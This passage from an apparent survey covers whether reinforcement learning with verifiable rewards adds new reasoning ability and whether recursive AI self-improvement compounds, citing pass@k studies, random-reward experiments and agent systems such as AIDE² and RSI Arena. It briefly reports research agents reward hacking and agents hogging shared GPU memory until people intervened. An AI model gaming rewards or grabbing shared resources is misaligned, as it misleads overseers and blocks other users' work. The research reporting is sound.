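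AlphaZero is a much larger example. The rules of chess and the training algorithm are short, but the trained network holds megabytes of information about openings, tactics and the value of pieces. The rules determine all of this information, but extracting it requires an enormous amount of computation.

In the 1940s, von Neumann thought that machines below some level of complexity could build only machines simpler than themselves, while machines above it could build more complex ones. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, suggest that language models will cross a similar threshold only when they can simulate and examine their own workings. They present this as a hypothesis about fully autonomous self-improvement, and they have no measure of a language model's complexity to test it with. AlphaGo Zero improved for 40 days without being able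 to simulate and examine its own workings.

The objection therefore holds for facts but not for their consequences. A model can improve at mathematics by computing, since the answers follow from premises it already has, but it can't discover a drug's side effects that way. In SEAL, the passage supplies facts that the model lacked, and the model works out what follows from them. Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity doesn't measure whether what a model learns is useful. A model could learn a lot of structure from rows of black and white cells without getting better at anything its users want it to do.

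## Whether training adds new ability or sharpens old ability

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) can only reinforce solutions that the model has already written. Some researchers conclude that it adds no new ability and only makes a model do reliably what its base model could do occasionally. If they are right, repeated RLVR stops improving the model once it can reliably match its base model's best work. Other researchers have designed experiments in which a trained model solves problems that its base model failed in a thousand attempts.

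### What pass@k measures

The usual test gives both models many attempts. Pass@$k$ is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$,

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

and the score on a benchmark is the average over its problems. In practice, researchers sample $n$ attempts, where $n$ is at least $k$, and count the $c$ correct ones. They then calculate what share of all possible groups of $k$ contains a correct attempt:

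$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Suppose a base model solves each problem in a set 2 percent of the time. After training, it solves half of them 90 percent of the time and never solves the other half.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2% | 45% |
| 8 | 15% | 50% |
| 35 | 51% | 50% |
| 256 | 99% | 50% |

The trained model is the better choice for a single answer, but the base model overtakes it at 35 attempts because training has removed the ability to solve half of the problems. This loss can't be detected from pass@1 alone, since a model that solved every problem 45 percent of the time would have the same pass@1 and would solve practically all of them within 16 attempts.

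A model that scores zero on a problem at large $k$ may still be able to solve it. A model with a 1 percent chance of solving it per attempt would fail all of 256 attempts about 8 percent of the time.

### The crossing curves

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, applied this test to models trained on mathematics, programming and geometry problems with pictures. In mathematics, they compared four models (Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, and Llama-3.1-8B) with versions that other researchers had trained by GRPO on GSM8K and MATH. The six mathematics benchmarks ranged from school arithmetic to the AIME.

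The trained models scored higher at small $k$, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science questions, the 32-billion-weight base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. On the AIME, one trained model started nearly 30 points ahead but eventually fell behind. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 fell steadily.

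Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR doesn't enable a model to solve problems that its base model can't. On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved nearly every problem that the trained model solved. Measured by perplexity, the trained model's solutions were also about as predictable to the base model as its own more typical solutions. That measurement covered only two AIME problems, with 16 solutions from each model.

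Distillation gave a different result. A Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's solutions beat its base model at every $k$ tested. Distillation trains a model on solutions it would not have generated, whereas RLVR only reweights solutions the model already generates.

The comparison of scores is solid, but it doesn't show that RLVR in general is limited. The models were small compared with those of leading companies, and their training was short. One programming model had 832 updates, while R1-Zero had 10,400. Yue and colleagues found that sampling 32 attempts per problem instead of 8 during training slightly improved pass@$k$, and they left open whether models trained in much larger runs could overtake the base model.

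### Right answers by luck

With enough attempts, a model can also reach a right answer by accident. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have a 23 percent chance of hitting a given answer within 256 attempts and a 64 percent chance within 1,024. Lucky guesses favour the base model, whose answers vary more.

To check whether the models were guessing, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems where fewer than 5 percent of attempts were right. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On the AIME, the base model had at least one for 5 of 6 problems, excluding one unclear case, and the trained model for 4 of 6. Guessing therefore doesn't explain most of the base model's rare successes, although the AIME samples are tiny. Programming is a better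 check because a program rarely passes a whole test suite by luck, and the curves crossed there too.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that some researchers judge RLVR more favourably after scoring the reasoning as well as the answer. An attempt then counts only if its steps are sound, which excludes correct answers the base model reached by luck. But a person or a fallible judge then has to assess the steps.

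Rewarding correct answers also does not guarantee better reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measures how much a model's answer changes when its reasoning is cut short, and whether a second model can infer the answer from the reasoning alone. It finds that outcome rewards alone do not ensure that the answer depends on the reasoning or that the second model can infer it. Training can therefore make a model more accurate without its written reasoning causing the improvement.

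### Gains from random rewards

If RLVR mostly brings out old ability, even a very poor training signal might work. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Spurious Rewards*. Rewards from an answer key raised its MATH-500 score by 29.1 points. Rewarding attempts by coin toss raised it by 21.4, rewarding only attempts that matched a popular wrong answer raised it by 24.1, and rewarding any attempt that put an answer in a box raised it by 13.8.

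The coin-toss result is puzzling because a reward unrelated to the attempt should not push the model in any direction on average. In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to GRPO's clipping, which limits how far one round of updates can change a probability. Suppose the limit is 20 percent. A token with a probability of 0.02 stops gaining at 0.024, but a token at 0.9 has an upper limit of 1.08, which no probability can reach. Both tokens also have a lower limit. Over many random updates, common tokens therefore tend to gain probability at the expense of rare ones, which strengthens habits from pretraining.

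One such habit in this model was reasoning in Python code without running it. The share of answers that did this rose from 65 to over 90 percent during training. Before training, answers with code were right 60.9 percent of the time and answers without it 28.0 percent. If those accuracies had stayed the same, a rise from 65 to 90 percent would have lifted the score from 49.4 to 57.6, and a rise to 100 percent would have lifted it only to 60.9. The increase in code use therefore explains about 8 to 12 of the 21 points.

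Some of the remaining gain may come from a starting score that was too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several RLVR papers, including this one, with official or standardised results for the same models and found discrepancies. They argue that training which improves reasoning should at least beat putting a few worked examples in the prompt. The Qwen base model's score also depends heavily on prompt format.

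### Leaked test problems

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offer the alternative explanation that the test had leaked into Qwen's pretraining data. They gave models the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6 percent of the problems and answered 53.6 percent correctly without seeing the full question. Llama-3.1-8B reproduced the text for 3.8 percent and answered 2.4 percent correctly. On a test published after Qwen's release, Qwen reproduced the missing text for none of the problems.

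Wu and colleagues then generated long arithmetic expressions that couldn't have leaked into the model's earlier training data, and repeated the training. Correct rewards produced steady gains beyond what they took to be the base model's ceiling. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model.

This is very strong evidence that the test had leaked, but weaker evidence that the leak caused the gains. Calculating a long expression is a different task from solving a competition problem, so a habit that helps with one may not help with the other. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines Qwen's internals for the mechanism and reports shortcuts to memorised answers. But it treats every question that changed from wrong to right as leaked, which assumes much of what it sets out to show.

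*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes that either clipping or leaked test problems explain the gains from random rewards. It argues that random rewards harm stronger models less because those models make fewer wrong attempts that could be rewarded by chance. It also says that its training problems don't appear in the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math, but this doesn't address whether MATH-500 leaked. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) considers the question open because the studies use different prompts, clipping settings and models.

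### Random rewards on fresh problems

The newest evidence comes from outside the Qwen family. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used OLMo-2, an open 7-billion-weight model whose developers released copies from many points in its pretraining. The test problems were synthetic, so the model couldn't have memorised them.

Model copies saved early in pretraining barely improved under any reward. Later copies improved with correct rewards but hardly at all with random ones. After pretraining switched to selected, task-focused text, some runs with random rewards also improved a lot. Mao and colleagues trained two copies, saved just before and just after that switch, on identical attempts with identical random rewards. When the later copy had written the attempts, the earlier copy gained 2.9 points on average and the later copy gained 13.7. Since the training data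 was the same, the difference must come from what the later copy had already learned.

Another experiment replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem step by step, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5 percent to as much as 68.5 percent. Without the instruction, accuracy never went above 23 percent. The model can't learn mathematics from a prompt with no problem in it, so the training must have made it use ability it already had.

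But 68.5 percent was the best of 32 runs, and average gains in these experiments were much smaller. Picking the best run requires comparing the results with correct answers, which brings back the information that the coin tosses left out.

These results show that a model's score can rise a lot without the model learning any new mathematics. But correct rewards can still do more than random ones. On the 2025 AIME, whose problems are newer than the training data of the models in Shao and colleagues' study, rewards based on the answer key worked clearly better than the other rewards, which changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

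### A few decisive tokens

"Sharpening" can mean making a model's most likely answers even more likely, which He and colleagues showed is the effect of training on votes or confidence. It can also mean making correct but unlikely answers more likely. RLVR can do this too, because it uses a verifier to identify correct answers. If RLVR only did the first, its gains could be reproduced without training by sampling the base model in a way that favours its likely answers even more.

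Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested power sampling on Qwen3-4B-Base. They aimed to draw each attempt in proportion to the fourth power of its probability, so an attempt twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. This raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 71.1 to 73.5 percent, far short of the 84.4 percent reached with RLVR. It gave no consistent gain on 120 AIME problems, because the model's most probable solutions to hard problems are often wrong and choosing them more often doesn't help.

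Next, they let the base model write and compared its top choice for each token with the trained model's. Where the two differed, at about 4 percent of positions, they used the trained model's choice. The results on the 120 problems show how much of the gain each change recovers:

| How the answer is produced | Single attempts correct |
| --- | --- |
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
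| The same opening, then the base model's own top choice wherever the models differ | 14.7% |
| The trained model's choice wherever the models differ | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

One opening word recovers about a third of the gain, which fits the view that RLVR triggers an existing way of working. The RLVR model's later choices matter more, and the base model's top choice is a poor substitute for them. RLVR has therefore taught the model where to depart from the base model's preferences. The base model can still continue from those points, since it writes the other 96 percent of the text. The few tokens taken from the RLVR model also change everything that follows them, and the answers become almost twice as long.

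This rules out the simplest account of sharpening, at least for this model and this sampling method. It is still compatible with Yue and colleagues' conclusion, because a token that the base model ranks second can be likely enough for the model to sample.

### Longer training

The argument that RLVR can go beyond the base model began with longer training runs. NVIDIA reported that after extended training with its ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) method, a model could solve problems that its starting model failed even with extensive sampling. That would contradict the idea that the base model sets a fixed limit. But NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that after thousands of updates the gains shrank, and the model stagnated or began to get worse.

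*Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes how a similar long run was engineered. The run filters problems during training, penalises distance from a reference model, and periodically replaces that reference with a newer version of the model being trained, so the model can keep changing. Starting from a 1.5-billion-weight model distilled from R1, the paper reports gains of 14.7 percent in mathematics, 13.9 percent in programming and 54.8 percent on logic puzzles. The much larger gain on puzzles suggests that RLVR adds most where earlier training left the most room for improvement. But these are gains in ordinary scores, so they can't show whether the starting model would have found the same solutions with more attempts.

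*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a smaller experiment in which 2,000 further updates after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0 to 40.8 percent. It also reports a test on 29 GSM8K problems that a Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the original model solved all 29. However, these problems weren't very hard for it, since 23.5 percent of its single attempts were right.

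Longer training doesn't help with a problem that the model never solves. Cai and colleagues tried to overcome this by training in three rounds. In each round, they found problems that the model solved rarely or not at all in 256 attempts, fine-tuned it on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of them, and then ran ordinary GRPO. Across five models and three mathematics tests, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points.

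So a model can learn to solve problems it couldn't solve before, with only a few demonstrations. But the new solutions came from the teacher, so this is better evidence that RLVR can build on a new idea than that it can produce one.

### Composing known steps

It is hard to tell whether a pretrained language model's solution is new, because nobody can search everything the model has learned. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided this problem in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* by training a small model from scratch on an artificial language, so they knew exactly what was in its training data.

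The language consists of rules for replacing strings of letters. For example, one rule shortens "ae" to "c" and another shortens "bc" to "a". The model was pretrained on long chains of single replacements, some shortening strings and some lengthening them. Its later task was to reduce a long string to a particular letter. It received a reward if it wrote its steps in the required form and ended on the right letter, whether or not the steps were valid.

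Answers could be at most 256 tokens long, and the ordinary step-by-step solution to most of the test problems was longer than that. To solve those problems, the model had to find shortcuts. It could turn "bae" directly into "a", which combines the two rules above, although it had never seen that done in one step.

Even with 1,024 attempts per problem, the pretrained model solved only 17.5 percent of the 80 test problems and none of the 32 hardest. After GRPO, the model reliably solved problems at these levels within 16 attempts. Single replacements became more dependable first. The model began using shortcuts more often after about 5,000 updates, and after about 12,500 it used them more than single replacements. By the end, it was mostly reusing shortcuts it had found earlier.

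Bootstrapping on the same problems improved faster at first but then levelled off. It trains on whole successful attempts, including any invalid steps that didn't prevent success. GRPO also learns from the failures. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed, and an invalid step appears in one success and five failures. With the advantages given earlier, the step's advantages sum to $1.73-5\times0.58\approx-1.2$, so GRPO makes the step less likely, while bootstrapping still learns it from the successful attempt.

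This is the clearest evidence that RLVR can produce a procedure that the pretraining data did not contain. Abdulsalam and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025), which also trained models to compose skills in an artificial task. They report a similar effect in a real language model, Qwen3-4B, which they trained to simplify logic circuits. After GRPO, the model produced short solutions within 16 attempts that the starting model rarely produced in 1,024, and the shortcuts carried over to new variables.

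The shortcuts are only partly new, though, because each one compresses steps the model could already perform. The length limit made the problems hard for the pretrained model, which might have solved many of them without shortcuts if the limit had been higher.

*Select and Improve* (2026) controlled which methods a model knew before RLVR and found that the training did not teach models a method they lacked. Some models had learned only to reason forwards from the start of a problem, some only backwards from the end, and some both. The single-method models carried their skill over to longer problems but then stalled at about 60 and 50 percent, with no improvement on the type of problem that called for the other method. Models that knew both methods learned when to use each.

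The two experiments are consistent if RLVR can join practised steps into longer ones but has trouble finding a different approach. What the model learns before RLVR would then determine how much RLVR can improve it. Abdulsalam and colleagues' results also support this, because when they varied the pretraining, the shortcuts emerged only if the model had learned to organise single replacements into longer reductions.

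### Whether one in a million counts

Both sides' arguments depend on what counts as being able to solve a problem. A language model gives every possible string of tokens some probability, so in the strictest sense any base model, even one with random weights, could produce any solution. Yue and colleagues recognise this and restrict their claim to realistic numbers of attempts, such as 128 or 1,024.

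A one-in-a-million solution lies well outside that range. A model making a million attempts has only a 63 percent chance of finding it. Someone can open a three-digit lock by trying up to a thousand settings without knowing the combination. If training raised the chance of finding the solution on each attempt from one in a million to one in two, we could reasonably call that a new ability.

Whether a model that succeeds on 2 percent of attempts already has a useful ability depends on whether the user can check its answers. A programmer with a good test suite can run 256 attempts and keep one that passes. Pass@$k$ describes this case, because it measures what a model can do together with a perfect verifier. A patient asking about symptoms has no such test and can't pick out the few right answers from about 250 wrong ones, so the relevant measure is pass@1, which shows what the model can do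 alone.

Even training that only makes known steps more reliable can make long tasks newly possible. Suppose a task consists of a number of steps, all of which must be right, and training raises the success rate of each step from 0.9 to 0.99:

| Steps | Before, one attempt | Before, 256 attempts | After, one attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 12% | nearly 100% | 82% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 73% | 61% |
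| 100 | 0.003% | 0.7% | 37% |

On the 20-step task, pass@256 shows no new ability because the untrained model almost always succeeds at least once in 256 attempts. On the 100-step task, the same improvement looks like a new ability. Tests with short solutions therefore tend to favour Yue and colleagues' conclusion that training sharpens existing ability, but tests with long solutions may not.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model can't correct them. If the model can correct its mistakes, long tasks are easier than the table suggests. If it always gets one step wrong, making the other steps more reliable won't help it complete the task. Getting that step right requires a new idea, and there is still little evidence that RLVR can provide one.

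For short runs on small models, the evidence mostly supports the view that RLVR sharpens old ability, if sharpening includes making rare correct answers more likely as well as reinforcing answers the model already favours. But the controlled experiments contradict the stronger claim that RLVR can never add ability, because they show that models can learn new combinations of steps they already know. Such combinations may account for much of what people call skill in mathematics.

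### What new theorems can show

If a model proves a theorem that nobody had proved before, its training text can't have contained the full proof. If a proof checker accepts the proof, luck isn't a concern either. Such a result would be strong evidence that models don't only repeat solutions they have seen.

We would learn much less about RLVR from such a proof, because it might come from the base model's knowledge, reinforcement learning, a search over millions of attempts, or a person who suggested the approach. Outsiders can't tell which of these mattered while training methods stay undisclosed. If a company also doesn't disclose how many problems its model tried and failed to solve, outsiders don't know the success rate either.

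To separate these causes, a company would have to run the base model on the same theorem with the same tools, proof checker, and number of attempts as the final system. If the base model also found a proof, RLVR would have reduced the computation needed to find one. If the base model failed while the trained model succeeded repeatedly, that would be good evidence of new ability, but the company would still have to show that the training between the two versions hadn't included worked solutions to similar problems.

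## Whether the gains make the next gains easier

Training that adds new ability once may add less of it the next time. If a model first gains 10 points and its gains then halve every round, its total gain never passes 20. More generally, if every gain is $q$ times the previous one, the total after $n$ rounds is

$$10\,(1+q+q^2+\dots+q^{n-1})$$

| Ratio $q$ | Total after 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | In the long run |
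| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 19.4 | 19.98 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 41.0 | 65.1 | 100 |
| 1 | 50 | 100 | No limit, steady growth |
| 1.1 | 61.1 | 159.4 | No limit, accelerating |

The ratios in published experiments are often low. The ratio was about 0.3 for the Gemma model that Qi and colleagues trained on its own verdicts, and most self-play systems levelled off within a few rounds. Chen and colleagues cite ECG-RSI, whose gains on seven outside benchmarks fell from 13.1 points to 3.0 and then 0.4.

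These ratios depend on the measurement scale, though. A model that goes from 50 to 75 to 87.5 percent gains half as many points in the second round as in the first, but it halves its errors both times. A percentage score stops at 100, and the last problems are usually the hardest, so gains in points tend to shrink even if the method of improvement is getting better.

### Why a rising score can't settle the question

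A test for recursion should compare an early improver with a late one, both working from the same starting point. An ordinary run doesn't provide this comparison, because the system and its improver change together.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with two states of a system, A and B, that both score zero. Any improver, good or bad, gains 0.1 from A and 0.8 from B. For example, a model in state B might already do the mathematics correctly but write its answers in a format the grader rejects, while a model in state A can't do the mathematics. If the early improver works on A and the late one on B, the later gain is eight times as large, although the two improvers are equally good.

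The same two measurements would also fit a world in which the starting points are alike and the late improver really is better:

| Explanation | Early improver on A | Early improver on B | Late improver on A | Late improver on B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B is easier to improve | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| The late improver is better | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Measured in the run | 0.1 | – | – | 0.8 |

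These explanations can be distinguished only with the two missing measurements. Chen and colleagues prove that if a system's state fully determines its improver, no number of extra runs of the same kind will help, whatever states they start from.

The swap test supplies the missing measurements because both improvers work on copies of one system with the same budget, and researchers then test the results on tasks that neither improver used. The copies have to be identical, since A and B show that equal scores don't imply equal states. Researchers also have to define the budget, because two improvers that make the same number of proposals can use very different amounts of computing.

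In one such test, on a system called MetaRSI, the original improver added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2. The result can depend on the underlying model. After rewriting itself, an improver called STOP beat its original version when it ran on GPT-4, but not on GPT-3.5 or Mixtral.

A more common experiment compares a run in which the improver can change with one in which it stays frozen. This measures whether letting the improver change is worthwhile over a whole run. It isn't a swap test, because after the first few rounds the two improvers are working on different systems.

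### What 90 studies tested

To find out how often researchers run these tests, Chen and colleagues searched a preprint archive for papers up to 17 October 2026 whose title or abstract mentions recursive self-improvement. They found 173, of which 106 had appeared since 1 September. Ninety describe an experiment on a system that the paper itself calls recursively self-improving.

Of these 90 studies, 60 percent tested the final system on tasks that were not used to choose it. Only 22 percent ran the full loop at least twice and tested each result, so most of the reported gains could depend on a lucky run. 37 percent compared the loop with another method that used the same amount of compute, which matters because sampling more answers from the original system can also raise a score.

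Of the 26 studies that claim a better improver, only four ran a full swap test with matched budgets. Three more used identical starting points but did not state that budgets were matched, seven compared a changing improver with a frozen one, nine made some other comparison, and three made none. The later improver won in three of the four full tests, and the results were mixed in the fourth, on STOP. Of the 23 studies that made any comparison, 22 favoured the new method. Improvers may be getting better, but researchers may also be less likely to publish comparisons that failed.

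An AI assistant did the first pass of the census, reading every paper and proposing every code. A person then coded a random sample of 30 papers without seeing the assistant's answers, and a third reader settled the 177 disagreements, siding with the person 174 times. The assistant was wrong on about one code in five. For the 22 self-described RSI studies in the corrected sample, the share with properly separate test tasks is 45 percent instead of 60, and the share with repeated runs is 14 percent instead of 22. The full census therefore probably overstates how careful the field is. The count of four strict tests is more reliable, because an independent coder checked all the improver comparisons.

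### A better model under a fixed procedure

Gains can make later gains easier in two ways. In the first, the training procedure stays the same and the model gets better at producing training material for it. Bootstrapping, RLVR and most self-play work this way.

The effect is real, but it reverses. With GRPO, a model learns only from groups that mix successes and failures. With eight attempts and a pass rate of $p$, the chance of such a mixed group is

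$$1-p^8-(1-p)^8$$

The chance that a group is mixed is 8 percent at a pass rate of 1 percent and 57 percent at a pass rate of 10 percent. At 50 percent, nearly every group is mixed. Up to this point, each gain makes the next one easier. After it, the chance falls again, to 57 percent at a pass rate of 90 percent and 8 percent at 99 percent. On any fixed set of problems, progress therefore tends to speed up and then slow to a stop.

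New problems can restart the process, as longer sums did when Zelikman and colleagues taught GPT-J to add. A proposer that always found problems of the right difficulty, with correct answers, could in principle keep the process going indefinitely. The self-play systems described earlier don't manage this because their labels get worse or their problems become repetitive.

A swap test for this first route would train two fresh copies of a base model, one on accepted attempts from the original model and the other on the same number from the trained model. The second copy would probably do better on hard problems because the trained model solves more of them. That would be an improver gain if "improver" includes the model, but it wouldn't show whether the next gain is larger.

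### AI that changes the procedure

The second way is for an AI system to change how improvement happens, for example by rewriting the search program, choosing the training data or deciding which experiment to run next. Four recent projects do this, and each leaves different parts to people.

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the Gödel machine's proofs with tests. It keeps an archive of coding agents (language models with software that lets them write and run code) that rewrite their own code. It assumes that skill at ordinary software engineering can serve as a measure of skill at improving the agent's own design, as Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. That assumption isn't safe, since Chen and colleagues point to later work in which an agent's own score diverged from its descendants' performance. The Darwin Gödel Machine's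 main test of its improver compares it with a frozen one. This tests whether self-rewriting helps over a run, but not whether a late agent is a better improver than an early one.

Srikanth and colleagues at Weco AI ran a swap test. Their system, AIDE², has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent edits code to raise a score on tasks such as training a small model, with a fixed sum of money to spend on each task. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the first agent's code. The system then runs the rewritten agent on all the tasks, grades it on data the agent never saw, and keeps the rewrite if the grade is the best so far.

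Over eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system kept seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. The rewritten agent balances trying new approaches against refining old ones, whereas the original always built on its best attempt so far. It also summarises its history, so its prompts are typically 7 to 50 times shorter.

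Seven accepted rewrites are weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose that all 99 were exactly as good as the original and that only noise separated their grades. The second grade would beat the first with probability 1/2, the third would be the best of three with probability 1/3, and so on, so the system would still accept

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1{100}\approx4.2$$

rewrites on average. (This is a benchmark that Chen and colleagues derive for any loop of this type. It assumes independent errors.) Two further runs of AIDE² kept two and four. One of the final agent's changes also repaired a grading script that had crashed whenever a single test case failed, which may account for part of the rise in its grade.

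The better evidence comes from four outside benchmarks that weren't used for selection. On these, the final agent matched or beat the engineers' agent, including on a weather-forecasting task unlike anything in the run. An earlier version, from step 47, did better than the final one on two of the four, so the gains didn't simply accumulate. On a separate set of tasks, the reward-hacking rate fell from 55 to 32 percent, although the loop never selected for less reward hacking.

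However, the outer agent was the engineers' own agent throughout, so the main run improved a research agent without changing the agent that made the improvements. To test for recursion, Srikanth and colleagues put the agent from step 47 in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the engineers' agent. Each made three runs of 50 steps, starting from the same inner agent. The average final grade was 0.780 with the step-47 agent and 0.782 with the engineers' agent. The step-47 agent got close to its final level in about 20 steps, while the engineers' agent took about 40, but Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive because there were so few runs.

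### Learning which experiments to run

*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents LM2LM, a method that uses reinforcement learning to train one language model to propose changes to how others are trained. The proposer, Qwen3.8-27B, has 27 billion weights. It receives a task and the results of earlier experiments, then suggests a change to the model's design, training objective or optimisation. A second model, GPT-6 Astra, turns the proposal into code.

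Lin and colleagues compared the trained proposer with its untrained version from identical starting points. Each version made four proposals for each of 78 combinations of a new task and past results, and the researchers trained a model on every proposal. The table gives the average reduction in prediction error compared with a standard recipe, and the share of proposals that made things worse. Ordinary models write text left to right, while diffusion models fill in many positions at once. The two columns use different units of error.

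| Proposer | Gain, ordinary models | Harmful | Gain, diffusion models | Harmful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained Qwen3.8-27B | −0.008 | 70% | −0.042 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Sol with 300 past experiments in its prompt | 0.006 | 30% | 0.049 | 0% |
| After LM2LM | 0.017 | 39% | 0.071 | 8% |

This is good evidence of an improver gain in the narrow sense. The trained model makes better proposals from the same start with the same number of tries, and its average proposal beat the best of four from the untrained model. It also did well on a family of models that Lin and colleagues had left out of its training. But the comparison excludes the roughly \$56,000 spent on generating the data and training the proposer.

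The proposer improves other models, which start from random weights, and nobody has used its proposals to train the next proposer, so there is no loop. The proposer itself improved through a procedure that people designed, with help from two OpenAI models. It is not known whether a proposer that has learned to improve small models could improve its own training.

### Agents that train a model for people to use

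*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave each of ten frontier models, acting as agents, the same 30-billion-weight base model from NVIDIA and six days to turn it into a useful assistant. Each agent had 1,000 hours of graphics processor (GPU) time and \$300 for its own model calls. The agents chose the data, wrote the training code and decided which version to submit. People set the rules, budgets and tests, and stepped in once, to stop agents from reserving so much memory that other agents' jobs couldn't start.

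All ten agents produced a working assistant. On a typical benchmark, the best assistant, trained by GPT-6 Astra, closed 76 percent of the gap between the base model and the assistant NVIDIA's staff had made from it. More computing time didn't reliably help. Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after 19 GPU-hours, and people preferred its model to two others whose agents had used about 1,000 GPU-hours each.

In the second stage, each agent received a few hundred votes from people who had compared its model's answers with another model's, and had three more days to improve the model. After a statistical correction for length and formatting, eight of the ten models moved closer to NVIDIA's assistant in people's ratings. The median gain was 28 points, which is modest, since a 100-point lead corresponds to winning 64 percent of votes. Benchmark scores barely changed. The model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash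 gained the most, and its median answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens. Every agent received votes, so the experiment can't show how much the models would have improved with three more days of training alone.

The project doesn't test recursion, because the ten agents stayed the same throughout. GPT-6 Astra trained a much weaker model and was no better at training models afterwards. The goal was also to approach the performance of an existing assistant. All ten agents started by fine-tuning on public instruction data, so earlier human work helped them a good deal.

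Written workflows help some agents more than others. In *AutoTrainess*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave agents ten hours on one processor to train small models, then repeated the experiment with written workflows for preparing data, running and evaluating the training, and keeping records. GPT-5.4's average score rose from 23.2 to 26.9 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 12.1 to 19.6. The companies' own instruction-trained versions of the small models scored 51.1.

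| System | What the AI changes | What people fix | Which claims the experiments address |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The code of coding agents | The tasks that decide what to keep | Better product, and the value of a changing improver over a run |
| AIDE² | The code of a research agent | The language models, tasks, budgets and selection rule | Better product, some accumulation, and an inconclusive test of improver gain |
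| LM2LM | The weights of a model that proposes experiments | The tasks, the reward formula and the supporting models | Improver gain, but without a loop |
| RSI Arena | The data, code and weights of another model | The base model, budgets, rules and tests | Better product, and accumulation over two stages in people's ratings |

None of the four provides evidence of compounding.

### What the developers report

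The companies that build frontier models have far more data on this than outside researchers, but most of what they publish describes who does the work. Claude's share of the code that Anthropic merges was still in the low single digits before February 2025. According to a September 2026 company post that Huang and colleagues cite, Anthropic's models led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February.

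| Company's figure | What it counts | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic: Claude wrote over 80% of merged code | Who wrote the code | How much sooner the work was finished |
| Anthropic: Claude leads 26% of AI research work | Who leads a task, as rated by Anthropic's own models | How important those tasks are |
| OpenAI: 3.1 days of agent work per day of human work | Hours | What an agent's hour is worth |

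AI can do a large share of the work and still speed up the whole project only a little. If writing code takes half of a project's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the project still takes 55 percent as long as before, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Even instant code would only double the speed. Anthropic has run into this limit, known as Amdahl's law. Human review of code has become the constraint there, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

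Asking staff how much faster they work doesn't solve the measurement problem. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR objected to the staff survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also argues that Anthropic overlooked the possibility of research accelerating substantially before AI fully automates it. The review covers models up to Claude Opus 4.6, so it doesn't apply to the stronger ones Anthropic has built since.

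### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) try to work out how strong the feedback would have to be for AI progress to keep accelerating without more researchers or chips. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration.

Their basic loop has three links. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and research effort produces better algorithms. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 percent. Progress in algorithms accelerates on its own if

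$$r\times e\times c>1$$

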